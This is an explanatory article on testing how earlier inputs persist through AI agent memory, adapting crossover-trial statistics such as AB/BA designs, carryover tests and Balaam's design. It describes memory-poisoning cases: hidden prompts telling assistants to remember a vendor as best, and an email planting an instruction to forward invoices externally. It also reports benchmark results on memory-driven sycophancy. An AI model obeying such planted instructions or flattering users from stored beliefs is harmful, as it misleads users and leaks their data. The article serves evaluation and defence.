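# Testing whether earlier inputs change the later behaviour of AI agents with memory

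## How an agent's past reaches its later behaviour

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a file system, to carry out tasks for a user. The model on its own keeps nothing from one task to the next. It works from the text in its context window, which it reads before producing its next words, and each new task or conversation, called a session, starts with a fresh window. Developers therefore give many agents a memory, which stores information outside the window for use in later sessions.

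Memory makes an agent's behaviour depend on its history, usually by design. A web page the agent read in March can therefore influence a recommendation in April, when nobody is looking at the page any more. Finding out whether this has happened is an experimental problem that medicine has long faced in another form. When investigators give the same patient two treatments in turn, the first may still be working when the second begins.

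### Retrieve, act, write

Most agents with memory run through the same cycle. At the start of a session the surrounding software fetches stored material that looks relevant to the request and puts it into the window. The agent does the task. Then some record of what happened goes back into the store. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, express the cycle in two equations, given here with slightly different lettering:

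$$c_t = R(M_{t-1}, \text{request}_t)$$

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \text{session}_t)$$

$M_t$ is the memory after session $t$. The first equation describes retrieval, where the context $c_t$ that the agent receives depends on the current request and the memory left by the previous session. The second describes writing, where an update rule $U$ takes the old memory and the record of the session and produces the new memory. In MemoryDojo, that record contains the request, the agent's messages, its tool calls, the tool outputs and the final answer. It leaves out the retrieved context because otherwise every write would copy the old memories in again.

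Most of the difficulty comes from the update rule. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, stresses that this rule does more than append. A well-designed system summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes, so a document stored in session 3 may survive to session 9 as half a sentence merged with other material. The agent's decisions also determine what the system writes to memory, and that material shapes later decisions, so one bad write can pollute the store for a long time.

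The equations simplify when memory is written. Yang and colleagues update it once, at the end of a session, whereas *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatGPT as extracting memories turn by turn and Claude as doing so at the end of a session. This difference matters less for a test than it might seem, because as long as the session boundary clears the context window, anything that gets from session 3 to session 9 has to pass through $M$ or something else that serves the same function.

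### An office assistant and a supplier

For example, an office assistant might answer purchasing questions for a small firm. In one session, a user asks it to summarise either document A, which praises a particular supplier of office furniture, or document B, a text of equal length that names the same supplier and its competitors without judging any of them. Some sessions later, a user asks where to order twenty desk chairs. The document is no longer in the context window, and nobody mentions it. The outcome is 1 if the assistant recommends the supplier praised in document A and 0 if it does not.

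Companies already attempt something close to this. Microsoft (2026) gives an invented example in which a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button, and the link behind it carries a hidden instruction to remember one cloud vendor as the best. Weeks later, the finance chief's assistant strongly recommends that vendor. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct real prompts of this kind from 31 ordinary businesses. These were attempts, and Microsoft notes that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. The researchers also showed a website saved in an assistant's memories as a trusted source. This shows that the input reached the memory store, but not whether it changed any recommendation. Document A is milder than these prompts because it contains praise and no instruction to remember anything.

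### Where an input can survive

A channel here is any place where an input can survive between sessions. Surveys sort channels by physical form. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes memory held as text, in the model's parameters, or in its internal states. *Learning to Remember* (2026) mainly separates memory outside the model, which people can usually read and update, from memory inside it. But someone running a test needs to know who can inspect a channel and who can wipe it.

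The simplest channel is a text file that the software loads into every session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, uses instruction files that the user writes and notes that the model writes for itself. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index into each session, whichever comes first, and the agent opens the more detailed files only when it needs them. OpenClaw, an agent program that keeps its memory as plain files in a workspace folder, loads a similar file called MEMORY.md. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, when that file grows too long, the program truncates the copy it loads and leaves the one on disk intact. A line about the supplier can therefore be on disk without reaching the model, so a tester should check the loaded copy to see what the agent saw.

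Files like these are the easiest channel to inspect and change, since anyone with access to the folder can read, edit or delete them. With a hosted assistant, the user can inspect and delete only what the company chooses to display. Some memory is also shared between users. In the workplace assistant described in Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, memory belongs to the chat room, and the whole workspace shares what the assistant learns in public rooms. The person who receives the chair recommendation may therefore never have seen document A.

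Searched stores hold more than would fit in the window, and the agent receives only the matches. The search commonly compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. Du points out that the hard part is returning the most useful records, which are often not the most similar ones. Whether an earlier input affects the agent through a searched store depends on the later question. A request about chairs may bring back document A when a request about catering does not. A null result from one probe (a fixed task or question given later to test whether the earlier input still has an effect) is therefore weak evidence about the next.

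Whoever runs the store can list its records and log what each query returned. Users of hosted services see less. ChatGPT can show sources beneath an answer, but OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that these may not show every factor that shaped the response. Resetting a store may not erase everything in it. OpenClaw's reset command clears the derived search data but keeps the memory files and past sessions, from which another command rebuilds the index.

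Summaries are a separate channel because they can outlast the material they summarise. Du describes "summarization drift", in which each round of compression drops rare details. An instruction never to call the production database directly might survive the first round but be gone by the third. A summary can also keep a conclusion after losing its source, which is the harder case for a test of influence. For example, it might keep "prefers this supplier for furniture" but omit that the preference came from a trade article. OpenClaw runs a scheduled background process, called dreaming, that scores recent notes and promotes some of them into the long-term file. The process excludes material that the system has recorded as untrusted, but this safeguard depends on the record being correct.

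To clear an earlier input from an agent's memory, someone has to find everything derived from it. OpenAI tells users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate memory saved from it, and that the memory summary they see may omit details. OpenClaw's "forget" command follows the recorded lineage from a session to the entries derived from it, but OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* says this is not "a general erasure of everything the agent has seen or written".

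An agent with a workspace also leaves working files behind. After reading document A, the assistant might save a draft shortlist with the supplier at the top, and a user who later clears the assistant's "memory" will probably leave that file in place. Scheduled tasks can also start a session that no user asked for. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual mechanism, called a "heartbeat". A timer wakes the agent, by default every 30 minutes, with a standing prompt to read a task file and carry out whatever it lists. The agent can write to that file itself, and OpenClaw supplies a template that explicitly invites it to. In the agent program tested in the paper, chat history was the only channel reset between sessions. The workspace's owner can read and delete all of these files but may not think to look for them.

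The last channel is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model on live use. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from user interactions, turns users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts the weights and checks the result against its test suites. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. One supplier article would probably have no noticeable effect among so much data. But the company is also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, where a single firm's sessions would have far more influence.

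Nobody can tell what a given session did to a model's weights by inspecting them. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) rates how well people can observe each part of a self-modifying agent: high for self-description files, medium for stored memory and very low for weights. These ratings are Tallam's judgement, not measurements, though they match what the product documentation implies. Resetting the weights requires an earlier saved copy of the model, which only the provider has if the model is hosted. Deleting every stored memory would not undo changes to the weights.

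### The crossover trial

In a crossover trial, each participant receives more than one treatment, in random order. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) describes the simplest form, the AB/BA design, in which half the participants get treatment A and then treatment B, and the other half get B and then A. Because investigators compare each person with themselves, differences between people don't affect the comparison, and the trial needs fewer participants than one that gives each group a single treatment.

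In a crossover trial, a period is the stretch of time in which a participant receives one treatment, and a sequence is the order of treatments, such as A then B. The direct effect is what a treatment does during the period in which the participant receives it. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues, 2025) defines carryover as the effect of a treatment "persisting into a subsequent period". A washout period is a gap without treatment that gives the earlier effect time to fade. For an agent, a session corresponds to a period and an input to a treatment. Washout is whatever someone does between exposure and test to remove the earlier input's influence, such as deleting a file or restoring an old copy of the weights.

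McKenzie and colleagues discuss trials that randomise whole groups. In one of their examples the group is an intensive care unit, which is in some ways more like an agent than a single patient is. Twenty-five units gave ventilated patients one class of acid-suppressing drug for six months and then switched to another class, while 25 other units did the reverse, with no washout in between. The patients differed from period to period, as an agent's tasks do, but the unit remained, along with any habits it had formed.

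Medical investigators mostly treat carryover as a nuisance. If a participant takes an active drug first and a placebo second, any lingering effect of the drug makes the placebo look better than it is, and the trial underestimates the drug. Li and colleagues cite Stephen Senn, a statistician who wrote a standard textbook on crossover trials, as saying that investigators should use the crossover design only where they can expect minimal carryover. Treatments that permanently change the patient, such as vaccines, are unsuitable. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*, which concerns trials on single individuals, recommends preventing carryover where possible by leaving a washout period between treatments, with its length based on knowledge such as the drug's half-life. But of the 83 glaucoma trials that Li and colleagues reviewed, only 34 reported a washout,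 and 35 had none and gave no reason.

Experiments on agents with memory aim to measure carryover. The basic AB/BA trial gets its efficiency by assuming that carryover is negligible, so experimenters need to be careful when borrowing medical designs. A lasting effect like a vaccine's, which is a reason to abandon the design in medicine, is a possible finding with agents. Experimenters also can't look up a half-life for the effect, because a sentence in a memory file is as legible after a year as after a day unless some process rewrites it.

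### Carryover as a difference between two histories

Carryover, for an agent, is the difference in its later behaviour between two histories that differ in one input. Let $Y_t$ be the outcome in session $t$, here whether the assistant recommends the supplier, and let the agent read one of the two documents in an earlier session $s$. Then

$$\text{carryover}(s,t) = E[Y_t \mid \text{A in session } s] - E[Y_t \mid \text{B in session } s], \qquad t > s,$$

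where $E$ stands for the average over many repetitions. The average is necessary because the same agent can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. If the assistant recommends the supplier in 60% of runs after document A and in 35% after document B (invented figures), the carryover is 25 percentage points. The lag is $t-s$, the number of sessions from the exposure to the probe. With $t=s$ the same subtraction gives the direct effect.

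The 35% baseline matters as much as the 60%, because the supplier may be a sensible choice for desk chairs, in which case an assistant that had not read document A would also recommend it fairly often. A single run in which the agent reads the praise and later names the supplier therefore can't show that the praise caused the recommendation.

"Differ in one input" refers to what reaches the agent from outside. Both histories contain the same earlier sessions, the same requests in between and the same final question, but the agent's own actions in between may differ. If document A leads the assistant to ask the supplier for a quotation in session 4, and the reply influences it in session 6, that influence counts as part of document A's carryover. Holding the intervening actions fixed would measure a narrower effect.

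The comparison agent has to read a neutral text in session $s$, rather than no text. An agent that read nothing has less material to summarise and fewer records to rank when it searches its memory. Either could cause a later difference in behaviour, even if the content of the text had no effect.

Tallam ran a small experiment that changed an agent's self-description file from careful to decisive, let the agent accumulate memories under the new description, and then restored the original file. The untouched agent scored 2.0 for decisiveness, the altered agent 7.0, and the restored agent 5.4, so about two thirds of the shift survived. This is decent evidence that resetting one channel can leave another still affecting behaviour, though the experiment covered only five tasks and one model family. But the memories came from interactions in which users repeatedly rewarded speed and confidence,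 and the untouched agent had none of those interactions. The remaining 3.4 points could therefore come from either the edited file or the users' preferences. Separating the two would require an agent that went through the same interactions under the original description.

As Tallam notes, a reviewer can see what a system has stored without knowing how strongly it will shape later decisions. For document A to have an effect at session $t$ through stored memory, it must change what the system writes, the change must survive every later update, retrieval must bring it into the context window, and the agent must act on it. If any of these steps fails, the carryover through stored memory is zero, however suspicious the stored note looks. *Learning to Remember* lists whether memory is "merely recalled" or causally improves later behaviour as a key design question for memory systems. Comparing histories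 answers the causal part directly, without requiring anyone to know which channel carried the influence, but it does not identify that channel.

No single agent can live through both histories, so the experimenter has to compare groups of runs, or copies of one agent.

### Wanted and unwanted carryover, and why one session is too few

The formula does not distinguish wanted effects from unwanted ones. If the assistant recommends the supplier because the purchasing manager told it a month earlier that the firm has a contract with them, memory is working as intended, but not if the recommendation traces back to a promotional article. Both inputs might leave the same sentence in the memory file. To tell wanted from unwanted carryover, a person has to judge where the input came from and whether it bears on the later task.

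PersistBench scores wanted and unwanted effects of memory separately. It has 100 samples in which a stored fact, such as a known preference, should help, and 400 in which stored facts should make no difference. Half of the 400 test for leakage from one area of life into another, and half test for sycophancy, where a stored belief leads the model to agree with the user. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy. These rates describe hard cases, because Pulipaka and colleagues built the benchmark using a search that favoured samples that provoked failures. They also rely on a second model to judge whether an answer shows inappropriate influence, and one answer cannot show whether the model would have flattered a user with no stored beliefs in the same way. Comparing the subsets is more informative. Good use of helpful memories correlated only weakly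 with resistance to harmful ones, so a single memory score would hide differences between models. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates for leakage and sycophancy, while Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful memories.

A test confined to one session can detect neither. If it covers the session in which the agent reads document A, it measures only the direct effect. If it puts the chair question to a fresh agent, that agent has no past to influence its answer. The direct effect is also a poor guide to later behaviour. An assistant might summarise the article neutrally, recommend nobody, and still save a note that the supplier is reliable, while another might endorse the supplier immediately and save nothing.

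The gap matters in security testing. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email with a planted instruction to forward invoices to an outside address. An agent without memory that obeys it may leak one invoice, while an agent with memory may store the instruction as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice. Xu and colleagues observe that existing benchmarks for planted instructions covered only the session in which the agent first encounters the malicious content. Yang and colleagues exclude that session from their behavioural scores because, they reason, the planted text can affect later sessions only through memory. This reasoning mostly holds, but their benchmark also preserves the state of the agent's working environment between sessions, so a file or message that the agent changed in the first session could also influence later behaviour.

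## The two-period crossover trial and its weak test for carryover

The AB/BA trial is the smallest crossover design that spans two sessions. In the supplier example, an evaluator would randomly assign half of the office assistants, each with its own memory, to the order AB and the other half to BA. In both sessions, the evaluator would ask the question about desk chairs after presenting the document, and would not clear any memory between sessions.

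The design needs both orders because, if every assistant read document A first, the evaluator could not separate the effect of changing documents from the effect of anything else that changed between the sessions, such as a model update or a rise in the supplier's prices.

### Four averages and two comparisons

Koner (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials*, reviews the field and starts from a model that treats each outcome as a sum of separate contributions. In the terms used here,

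$$Y = \mu + \pi_j + \tau_{\text{current}} + \lambda_{\text{previous}} + S + e.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $\pi_j$ is whatever raises or lowers all outcomes in session $j$. The term $\tau$ is the direct effect of the document the agent reads in the current session, and $\lambda$ is the carryover from the document it read in the previous one, which is zero in session 1. $S$ is the agent's own lasting tendency to recommend the supplier, and $e$ is the random variation in a single session. $S$ and $e$ average out to zero, which leaves these expected outcomes:

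| Sequence | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 1 minus session 2 | Sum of both sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | $\mu+\pi_1+\tau_A$ | $\mu+\pi_2+\tau_B+\lambda_A$ | $\pi_1-\pi_2+\tau_A-\tau_B-\lambda_A$ | $2\mu+\pi_1+\pi_2+\tau_A+\tau_B+\lambda_A$ |
| BA | $\mu+\pi_1+\tau_B$ | $\mu+\pi_2+\tau_A+\lambda_B$ | $\pi_1-\pi_2-\tau_A+\tau_B-\lambda_B$ | $2\mu+\pi_1+\pi_2+\tau_A+\tau_B+\lambda_B$ |

Write $\tau=\tau_A-\tau_B$ for the direct effect of A compared with B, and $\lambda=\lambda_A-\lambda_B$ for the carryover gap between them. The treatment estimate $\hat\tau$ is half the difference between the two groups in the fourth column. The session effects cancel, and on average it equals

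$$E[\hat\tau] = \tau - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda.$$

The carryover estimate $\hat\lambda$ is the difference between the groups' sums. Both groups read both documents and completed both sessions, so the document and session effects cancel, leaving only $\lambda$.

Suppose the assistants recommend the supplier 60% of the time in sessions where they read document A and 20% of the time in sessions where they read document B (invented rates). Suppose also that reading document A raises the rate in the next session by 16 percentage points, while document B is neutral and adds nothing. Carryover can then occur only in the AB sequence, as Li and colleagues note for a drug and a placebo.

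| Sequence | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 1 minus session 2 | Sum of both sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 60% | 36% | 24 | 96 |
| BA | 20% | 60% | −40 | 80 |

The treatment estimate is half of 24 + 40, or 32 points, which understates document A's direct effect of 40 points. The carryover estimate is 96 − 80 = 16 points, which is correct. If the model is right, a trial with unlimited data would give these same estimates.

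The bias can also go the other way. An assistant might save a note that document A was an advertisement and recommend the supplier less often afterwards. If that lowered the AB group's recommendation rate in the second session by 10 points, the treatment estimate would be 45. In *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials*, Shi and Ye (2024) derive both directions of bias from random assignment alone, without assuming normally distributed outcomes. Carryover in the same direction as the treatment makes the trial less likely to find an effect, while carryover in the opposite direction is more dangerous because it can produce false positives.

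### What else could produce the same numbers

Comparing the sums measures only the difference between the two carryovers. Document B names the supplier too, and an assistant may favour a name it finds in its notes whatever the notes say about it. If document B also raised the next session's rate by 16 points, the BA group's second rate would be 76% instead of 60%. Both sums would then be 96 and the carryover estimate would be zero, even though memory had shifted behaviour in both groups' second sessions. The difference is the right quantity for testing whether praise outlasts a neutral mention, but it is not enough for testing whether memory affected the agents at all.

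Even the gap depends on the assumption that a document has the same direct effect in both sessions. Suppose nothing carries over, but a competitor runs out of chairs between the sessions, so that assistants reading the neutral document now recommend the supplier 36% of the time instead of 20%. Those reading document A stay at 60%, perhaps because no document could raise their rate much further. The direct effect has fallen from 40 points to 24, and the four rates are exactly those in the table above. Statisticians call this a treatment-by-period interaction. Koner explains why no analysis can separate it from carryover in this design. Four averages allow three comparisons. One measures the difference between sessions, another measures the difference between treatments, and the third combines carryover with the interaction.

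A chance difference between the groups also affects that comparison. Suppose the true direct effect is 32 points, nothing carries over, all rates rise by 8 points in session 2, and the assistants in the AB group happen to be 8 points more inclined towards the supplier. The rates are again 60, 36, 20 and 60. Random assignment makes such differences zero on average, but any single trial will have some, and they are the main reason the carryover estimate is so imprecise.

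### Why the carryover estimate is imprecise

Assistants differ in lasting ways. One may work for a firm that already buys from the supplier, while another may have in its memory a complaint about late deliveries. Let $s_b^2$ be the variance between agents due to these differences ($S$ in the model), and $s_w^2$ the variance within an agent from session to session ($e$). Let $n$ agents follow each sequence.

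Subtracting an agent's second outcome from its first removes $S$, because the same $S$ is in both. The difference has variance $2s_w^2$, and its average over $n$ agents has variance $2s_w^2/n$. Comparing two independent groups doubles this to $4s_w^2/n$, and halving the result divides it by four:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{s_w^2}{n}.$$

Adding the two outcomes counts $S$ twice. Each agent's sum has variance $4s_b^2+2s_w^2$, so the difference between the groups' average sums has variance

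$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\lambda) = \frac{8s_b^2+4s_w^2}{n}.$$

If the two sources of variance are equal, the carryover estimate has 12 times the variance of the treatment estimate, and its standard error (the typical size of its random error) is about three and a half times as large. The variance ratio is higher if agents differ from one another more than they vary from session to session. Making the agents identical at the start would remove $s_b^2$ but still leave a ratio of 4. These formulas assume constant variances, so they are only a guide for yes/no outcomes, where the variance changes with the rate.

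By the same arithmetic, a crossover trial needs fewer participants than a parallel-group trial, which is why investigators like the design. In a parallel-group trial, each participant gets only one treatment, and the estimate has variance $2(s_b^2+s_w^2)/n$ with $n$ participants per group. Shi and Ye express the reduction in terms of the correlation between a participant's two outcomes, $\rho = s_b^2/(s_b^2+s_w^2)$. Without carryover, a crossover trial needs only $(1-\rho)/2$ times as many participants, which is a quarter as many when $s_b^2=s_w^2$. The comparison that isolates carryover doesn't benefit from this reduction because it compares different agents.

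### The two-stage procedure

In 1965 the statistician James Grizzle proposed using the carryover estimate to decide how to analyse the rest of the trial. The investigator first tests whether the two groups' sums differ significantly. If they don't, the investigator estimates the treatment effect from both periods. If they do, the investigator compares the groups on the first period alone, where nothing can have carried over. Grizzle knew that the preliminary test was weak and recommended running it at the 10% significance level instead of the usual 5%.

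The two-stage procedure became standard. The statisticians Michael Hills and Peter Armitage endorsed it in 1979, according to Kabaila and Vicendese (2011) in *The Performance of a Two-Stage Analysis of ABAB/BABA Crossover Trials*. Senn (2020) recalls in *Testing Times* that when he joined a pharmaceutical company in 1987, its programmers had automated the whole procedure, so that a user supplied the data and received a p-value.

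Peter Freeman refuted the procedure in 1989 by analysing it as a whole. Each test has the correct error rate on its own, but together they give false positives for a treatment effect too often, even when there is no carryover, and more often when there is.

Senn showed how this happens by simulating 1,000 trials of 24 patients with no treatment effect, no carryover and a correlation of 0.7 between a patient's two outcomes. A test at the 5% level should give about 50 false positives. The ordinary crossover analysis gave 50 and the first-period analysis 53, but the two-stage procedure gave 91. The excess came almost entirely from the 99 trials in which the carryover test was significant. The first-period test then found a treatment effect in 48 of those trials, an error rate of nearly 50% instead of the nominal 5%.

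This happens because the carryover test and the first-period test share data. The carryover test compares the groups' sums over both periods, and the first-period difference is one of the two parts of that comparison. If the variances are equal in both periods, the correlation between the carryover and first-period estimates is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, or 0.92 at $\rho=0.7$. Senn found the same value in the simulated trials. The usual crossover estimate is uncorrelated with the carryover estimate, so the preliminary test does not distort it.

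In the supplier example, chance might put most of the firms that already like the supplier into the AB group. Their assistants would recommend it more often in both sessions, so the sums would differ between the groups. The crossover estimate would be unaffected because it compares each assistant with itself. But an evaluator following Grizzle would read the difference as carryover and use only the first session's data, where the imbalance looks like an effect of document A. Senn concludes that in practice the test mostly detects unlucky randomisations, and that the investigator then switches to the analysis that such randomisations distort most.

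Longer trials can have the same problem. Kabaila and Vicendese studied a four-period version, ABAB against BABA, in which investigators can estimate the carryover gap without interference from differences between participants. When investigators chose the analysis by a preliminary test, the resulting 95% confidence intervals still contained the true treatment effect only 47% of the time in the worst case. Adding participants does not raise that minimum, but only changes the size of carryover at which it occurs.

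In 1996 Senn published a correction for statisticians who insisted on using the procedure. As Koner describes it, the first-period test is run at the product of the two tests' significance levels, which is usually 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. When there is no carryover, 90% of trials go to the crossover analysis and contribute 4.5 percentage points of false positives. The other 10% contribute at most half a point, so the total is no more than 5%. The drawback is that the first-period comparison, which is already less precise, must meet a much stricter significance level.

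Freeman recommended a Bayesian analysis by Andrew Grieve, which combines the data with prior beliefs about carryover. In a comment on Senn's article, Grieve later called his analysis seriously flawed because it treats the size of the carryover as unrelated to the size of the treatment effect. In medicine, a drug that does little while the patient takes it is unlikely to do more afterwards. This is less certain for agents, because an input can leave a lasting note in an agent's memory without having any direct effect.

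Researchers continued to use the two-stage procedure long after it was refuted. In *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy* (2018), investigators tested each outcome for carryover, using patients' scores from just before each treatment period. They found carryover for a simple calculation test and analysed only the first period for that outcome, while keeping both periods for others. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson’s disease* (2023) identified 36 AB/BA trials, of which only six gave any information suggesting that carryover was minimal. Four of those six relied on a non-significant carryover test. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, was still warning statisticians not to use the procedure more than thirty years after Freeman.

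Senn's alternative is to deal with carryover before the trial begins, and *The controversy over the AB/BA design* calls adequate washout "the only defence". However, washout does not remove every kind of carryover. Shi and Ye discuss an HIV-prevention trial in which young women used a monthly vaginal ring for one period and took daily pills for the other. Someone who has become used to the ring, which needs no attention for a month, may find daily pills harder to keep up. A washout would not remove that habit, and it would have been unethical because it would have left participants without protection.

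### How much carryover a crossover trial can tolerate

Some carryover will therefore remain in many trials, and its practical importance depends on its size. Willan and Pater (1986), in *Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial*, asked how large it has to be before investigators would do better with parallel groups. Carryover shrinks the crossover estimate from $\tau$ to $\tau-\lambda/2$, but that estimate also has a much smaller standard error. Dividing each expected estimate by its standard error shows which trial is more likely to detect the effect. For carryover in the same direction as the treatment, the crossover is more powerful when

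$$\frac{\lambda}{\tau} < 2-\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With equal variances ($\rho=0.5$) the limit is 1, so the crossover has the advantage until carryover is as large as the treatment effect. With $\rho=0$ the limit is 0.59. In the supplier example the ratio is 16/40 = 0.4, so an evaluator who only wanted to detect the direct effect would do better with the crossover at any $\rho$ of zero or more, even though it would estimate the effect as 32 instead of 40. Willan and Pater concluded that in many medical situations carryover is unlikely to be large enough to reverse the advantage.

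This is less reassuring for agents, whose stored notes may not fade. If the note "prefer this supplier" were as effective in session 2 as the article was in session 1, the AB group would recommend the supplier 60% of the time in both sessions. The treatment estimate would fall to 20 points, half the true effect, and with equal variances the ratio would equal the limit.

Willan (1988), in *Using the Maximum Test Statistic in the Two-Period Crossover Clinical Trial*, showed that estimating $\lambda/\tau$ from the trial's own data and choosing the analysis accordingly amounts to running both tests and keeping the larger test statistic, which requires a stricter threshold for significance. Koner adds that this approach is safe only if treatments with no direct effect also have no carryover gap, and agents may not meet that condition.

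### Liu and Zhang's analysis

Political scientists have recently begun using the design in survey experiments and checking for carryover afterwards. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, examine this check under weaker assumptions than Freeman's, allowing unequal groups, outcomes that are not normally distributed, and effects that vary from person to person. They confirm that the estimate from both periods is biased by half the difference in average carryover between the two sequences. Individual carryover can therefore be large and varied without causing bias, as long as its average is the same in both sequences.

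In one demonstration, Liu and Zhang use a real survey in which 453 people rated government spending on a three-point scale, once with the wording "welfare" and once with "assistance to the poor". The wording changed the answers by 0.28 points, and the carryover test was not significant. Liu and Zhang then added artificial carryover by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answer of everyone who had seen "welfare" first. The test was still not significant. An analyst relying on it would have used both periods in each case, and the estimate from the altered data would have been wrong because of the added carryover.

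They also compare the carryover test with a test of the treatment effect that uses only the trial's first period. The carryover test always has less power if people's answers in the two periods are not negatively correlated and the carryover gap is no larger than the treatment effect. The first condition held for 29 of the 30 study outcomes they could check. In the spending survey, the smallest treatment effect that the first period could detect with 80% power was 0.20 points, compared with 0.34 for the carryover gap. The ratio, 1.71, is close to the 1.73 that the variance formulas above give when $s_b^2=s_w^2$.

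If the trial is too small for a reliable carryover test, a null result is weak evidence that there is no carryover. A trial large enough for a reliable test would have revealed the treatment effect in the first period alone, making the second unnecessary. Liu and Zhang also cite a worked example from 1980 by the statistician Byron Brown, in which detecting a carryover effect large enough to matter takes ten times the sample that a parallel-group trial needs to detect the treatment effect.

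Using the carryover test to choose the analysis also makes the reported uncertainty too small. In a calibration to the spending survey, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 92.4% of the time when the carryover gap was zero, but only 43.3% of the time when it was 0.19 points. Larger samples make this worse at first, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. In a calibration to another survey, coverage fell to about 37% as the sample grew, and recovered only because the carryover test came to reject almost every time, so the analyst used only the first period. If there is a gap and the analyst always uses both periods, coverage falls towards zero as the sample grows.

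Liu and Zhang recommend reporting how large the carryover gap would have to be to overturn the conclusion. If $t$ is the treatment estimate divided by its standard error, the smallest such gap, as a multiple of the estimate, is

$$2\left(1-\frac{1.96}{|t|}\right).$$

For $t=6$ this is 1.35. If the supplier trial gave an estimate of 32 points with $t=6$, the gap would have to reach about 43 points, in the direction that inflates the estimate, to make the direct effect of document A statistically indistinguishable from zero. Across eight published papers with significant results, the estimated gap averaged 0.35 times the treatment estimate, while the gap needed to overturn the result averaged 1.17 times that estimate. Liu and Zhang therefore still endorse the design, but they ask investigators to use knowledge of the subject to argue that the gap is small, instead of inferring it from a test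 that fails to detect carryover.

This advice is sensible for studying the direct effect but less useful for evaluating agent memory, where the aim is to measure the gap itself. Using only the first session doesn't help either, because by definition it contains no carryover.

### A null result in a trial of agents

Suppose an evaluator runs the supplier trial with 50 assistants per sequence and asks several purchasing questions in each session to get a finer score than yes or no. Let $s_b$ and $s_w$ both be 25 percentage points (invented figures, like the rates). The treatment estimate has a standard error of 3.5 points, so an expected estimate of 32 points is almost certain to be significant. The carryover estimate has a standard error of 12.2 points. The evaluator would miss the 16 points of real carryover in about three trials out of four at the usual 5% level, and in more than six out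 of ten at Grizzle's 10% level.

A non-significant carryover test in an AB/BA evaluation such as this one is poor evidence that memory had no effect. A report of the trial could truthfully state that the article had a strong immediate effect and that the test found no significant carryover, and a reader might well conclude that the effect ends with the session. But the 95% confidence interval for carryover would extend about 24 points either side of the estimate, so an estimate of 5 points would be compatible with anything from −19 to 29. Evaluators should publish that interval, because the word "non-significant" doesn't show how wide it is.

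Bioequivalence trials establish whether two versions of a medicine reach the blood to the same extent. In its 2010 guideline for these trials, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) said a statistical test for carryover was "not considered relevant" and forbade basing any decision about the analysis on it. Investigators instead check for carryover more directly, by measuring how much of the drug is still in the blood before the second treatment. They exclude a participant's data for that period if the level exceeds 5% of the peak. An international guideline replaced the applicable parts of this guidance in January 2025, according to EMA's *Investigation of bioequivalence*.

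The equivalent for an agent is to inspect its memory and files before session 2. This is worth doing, and it can show that document A left a trace. But while 5% of the peak blood concentration is reliably small, there is no comparable scale for stored text, and six words can be enough to determine which supplier the agent chooses for the chairs. The EMA guideline also notes that the check fails for substances the body produces itself, because nobody can tell the leftover drug from the natural supply. An assistant whose memory already contained favourable remarks about the supplier would pose much the same difficulty.

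A significant result on the carryover test would not prove carryover, because the groups may have differed by chance or the article may have had a different effect in the second session. In the AB/BA trial, no agent reads the same document twice. Adding AA and BB sequences would let the evaluator compare agents that read the same document in session 2 after different documents in session 1.

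## Sequences and random orders that make carryover estimable

Statisticians call the set of four sequences AA, AB, BA and BB Balaam's design, and *Higher Order C(t, p, s) Crossover Designs* dates it to 1968. An evaluator assigns a quarter of the assistants to each sequence at random and otherwise runs the trial as before. The information about carryover is in session 2, shown here with invented rates that match the earlier example:

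| Sequence | Expected outcome in session 2 | Recommends the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| AA | $\mu+\pi_2+\tau_A+\lambda_A$ | 66% |
| BA | $\mu+\pi_2+\tau_A+\lambda_B$ | 60% |
| AB | $\mu+\pi_2+\tau_B+\lambda_A$ | 36% |
| BB | $\mu+\pi_2+\tau_B+\lambda_B$ | 20% |

The AB and BB assistants differ only in what they read in session 1, so the 16-point difference between their rates is document A's carryover relative to document B's when the current input is B. Comparing AA with BA gives the corresponding carryover when the current input is A, which is 6 points. A competitor running out of chairs between the sessions could be mistaken for carryover in the AB/BA trial, but not here, because it would raise the AB and BB rates equally.

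The gap between 16 and 6 points could be real, because an old note can sway an assistant less when the assistant has just read praise for the supplier. Koner distinguishes a treatment's carryover onto itself from its carryover onto a different treatment, and points out that the usual model assumes the two are equal. That assumption seems doubtful for stored text, so an evaluator should report both comparisons before averaging them.

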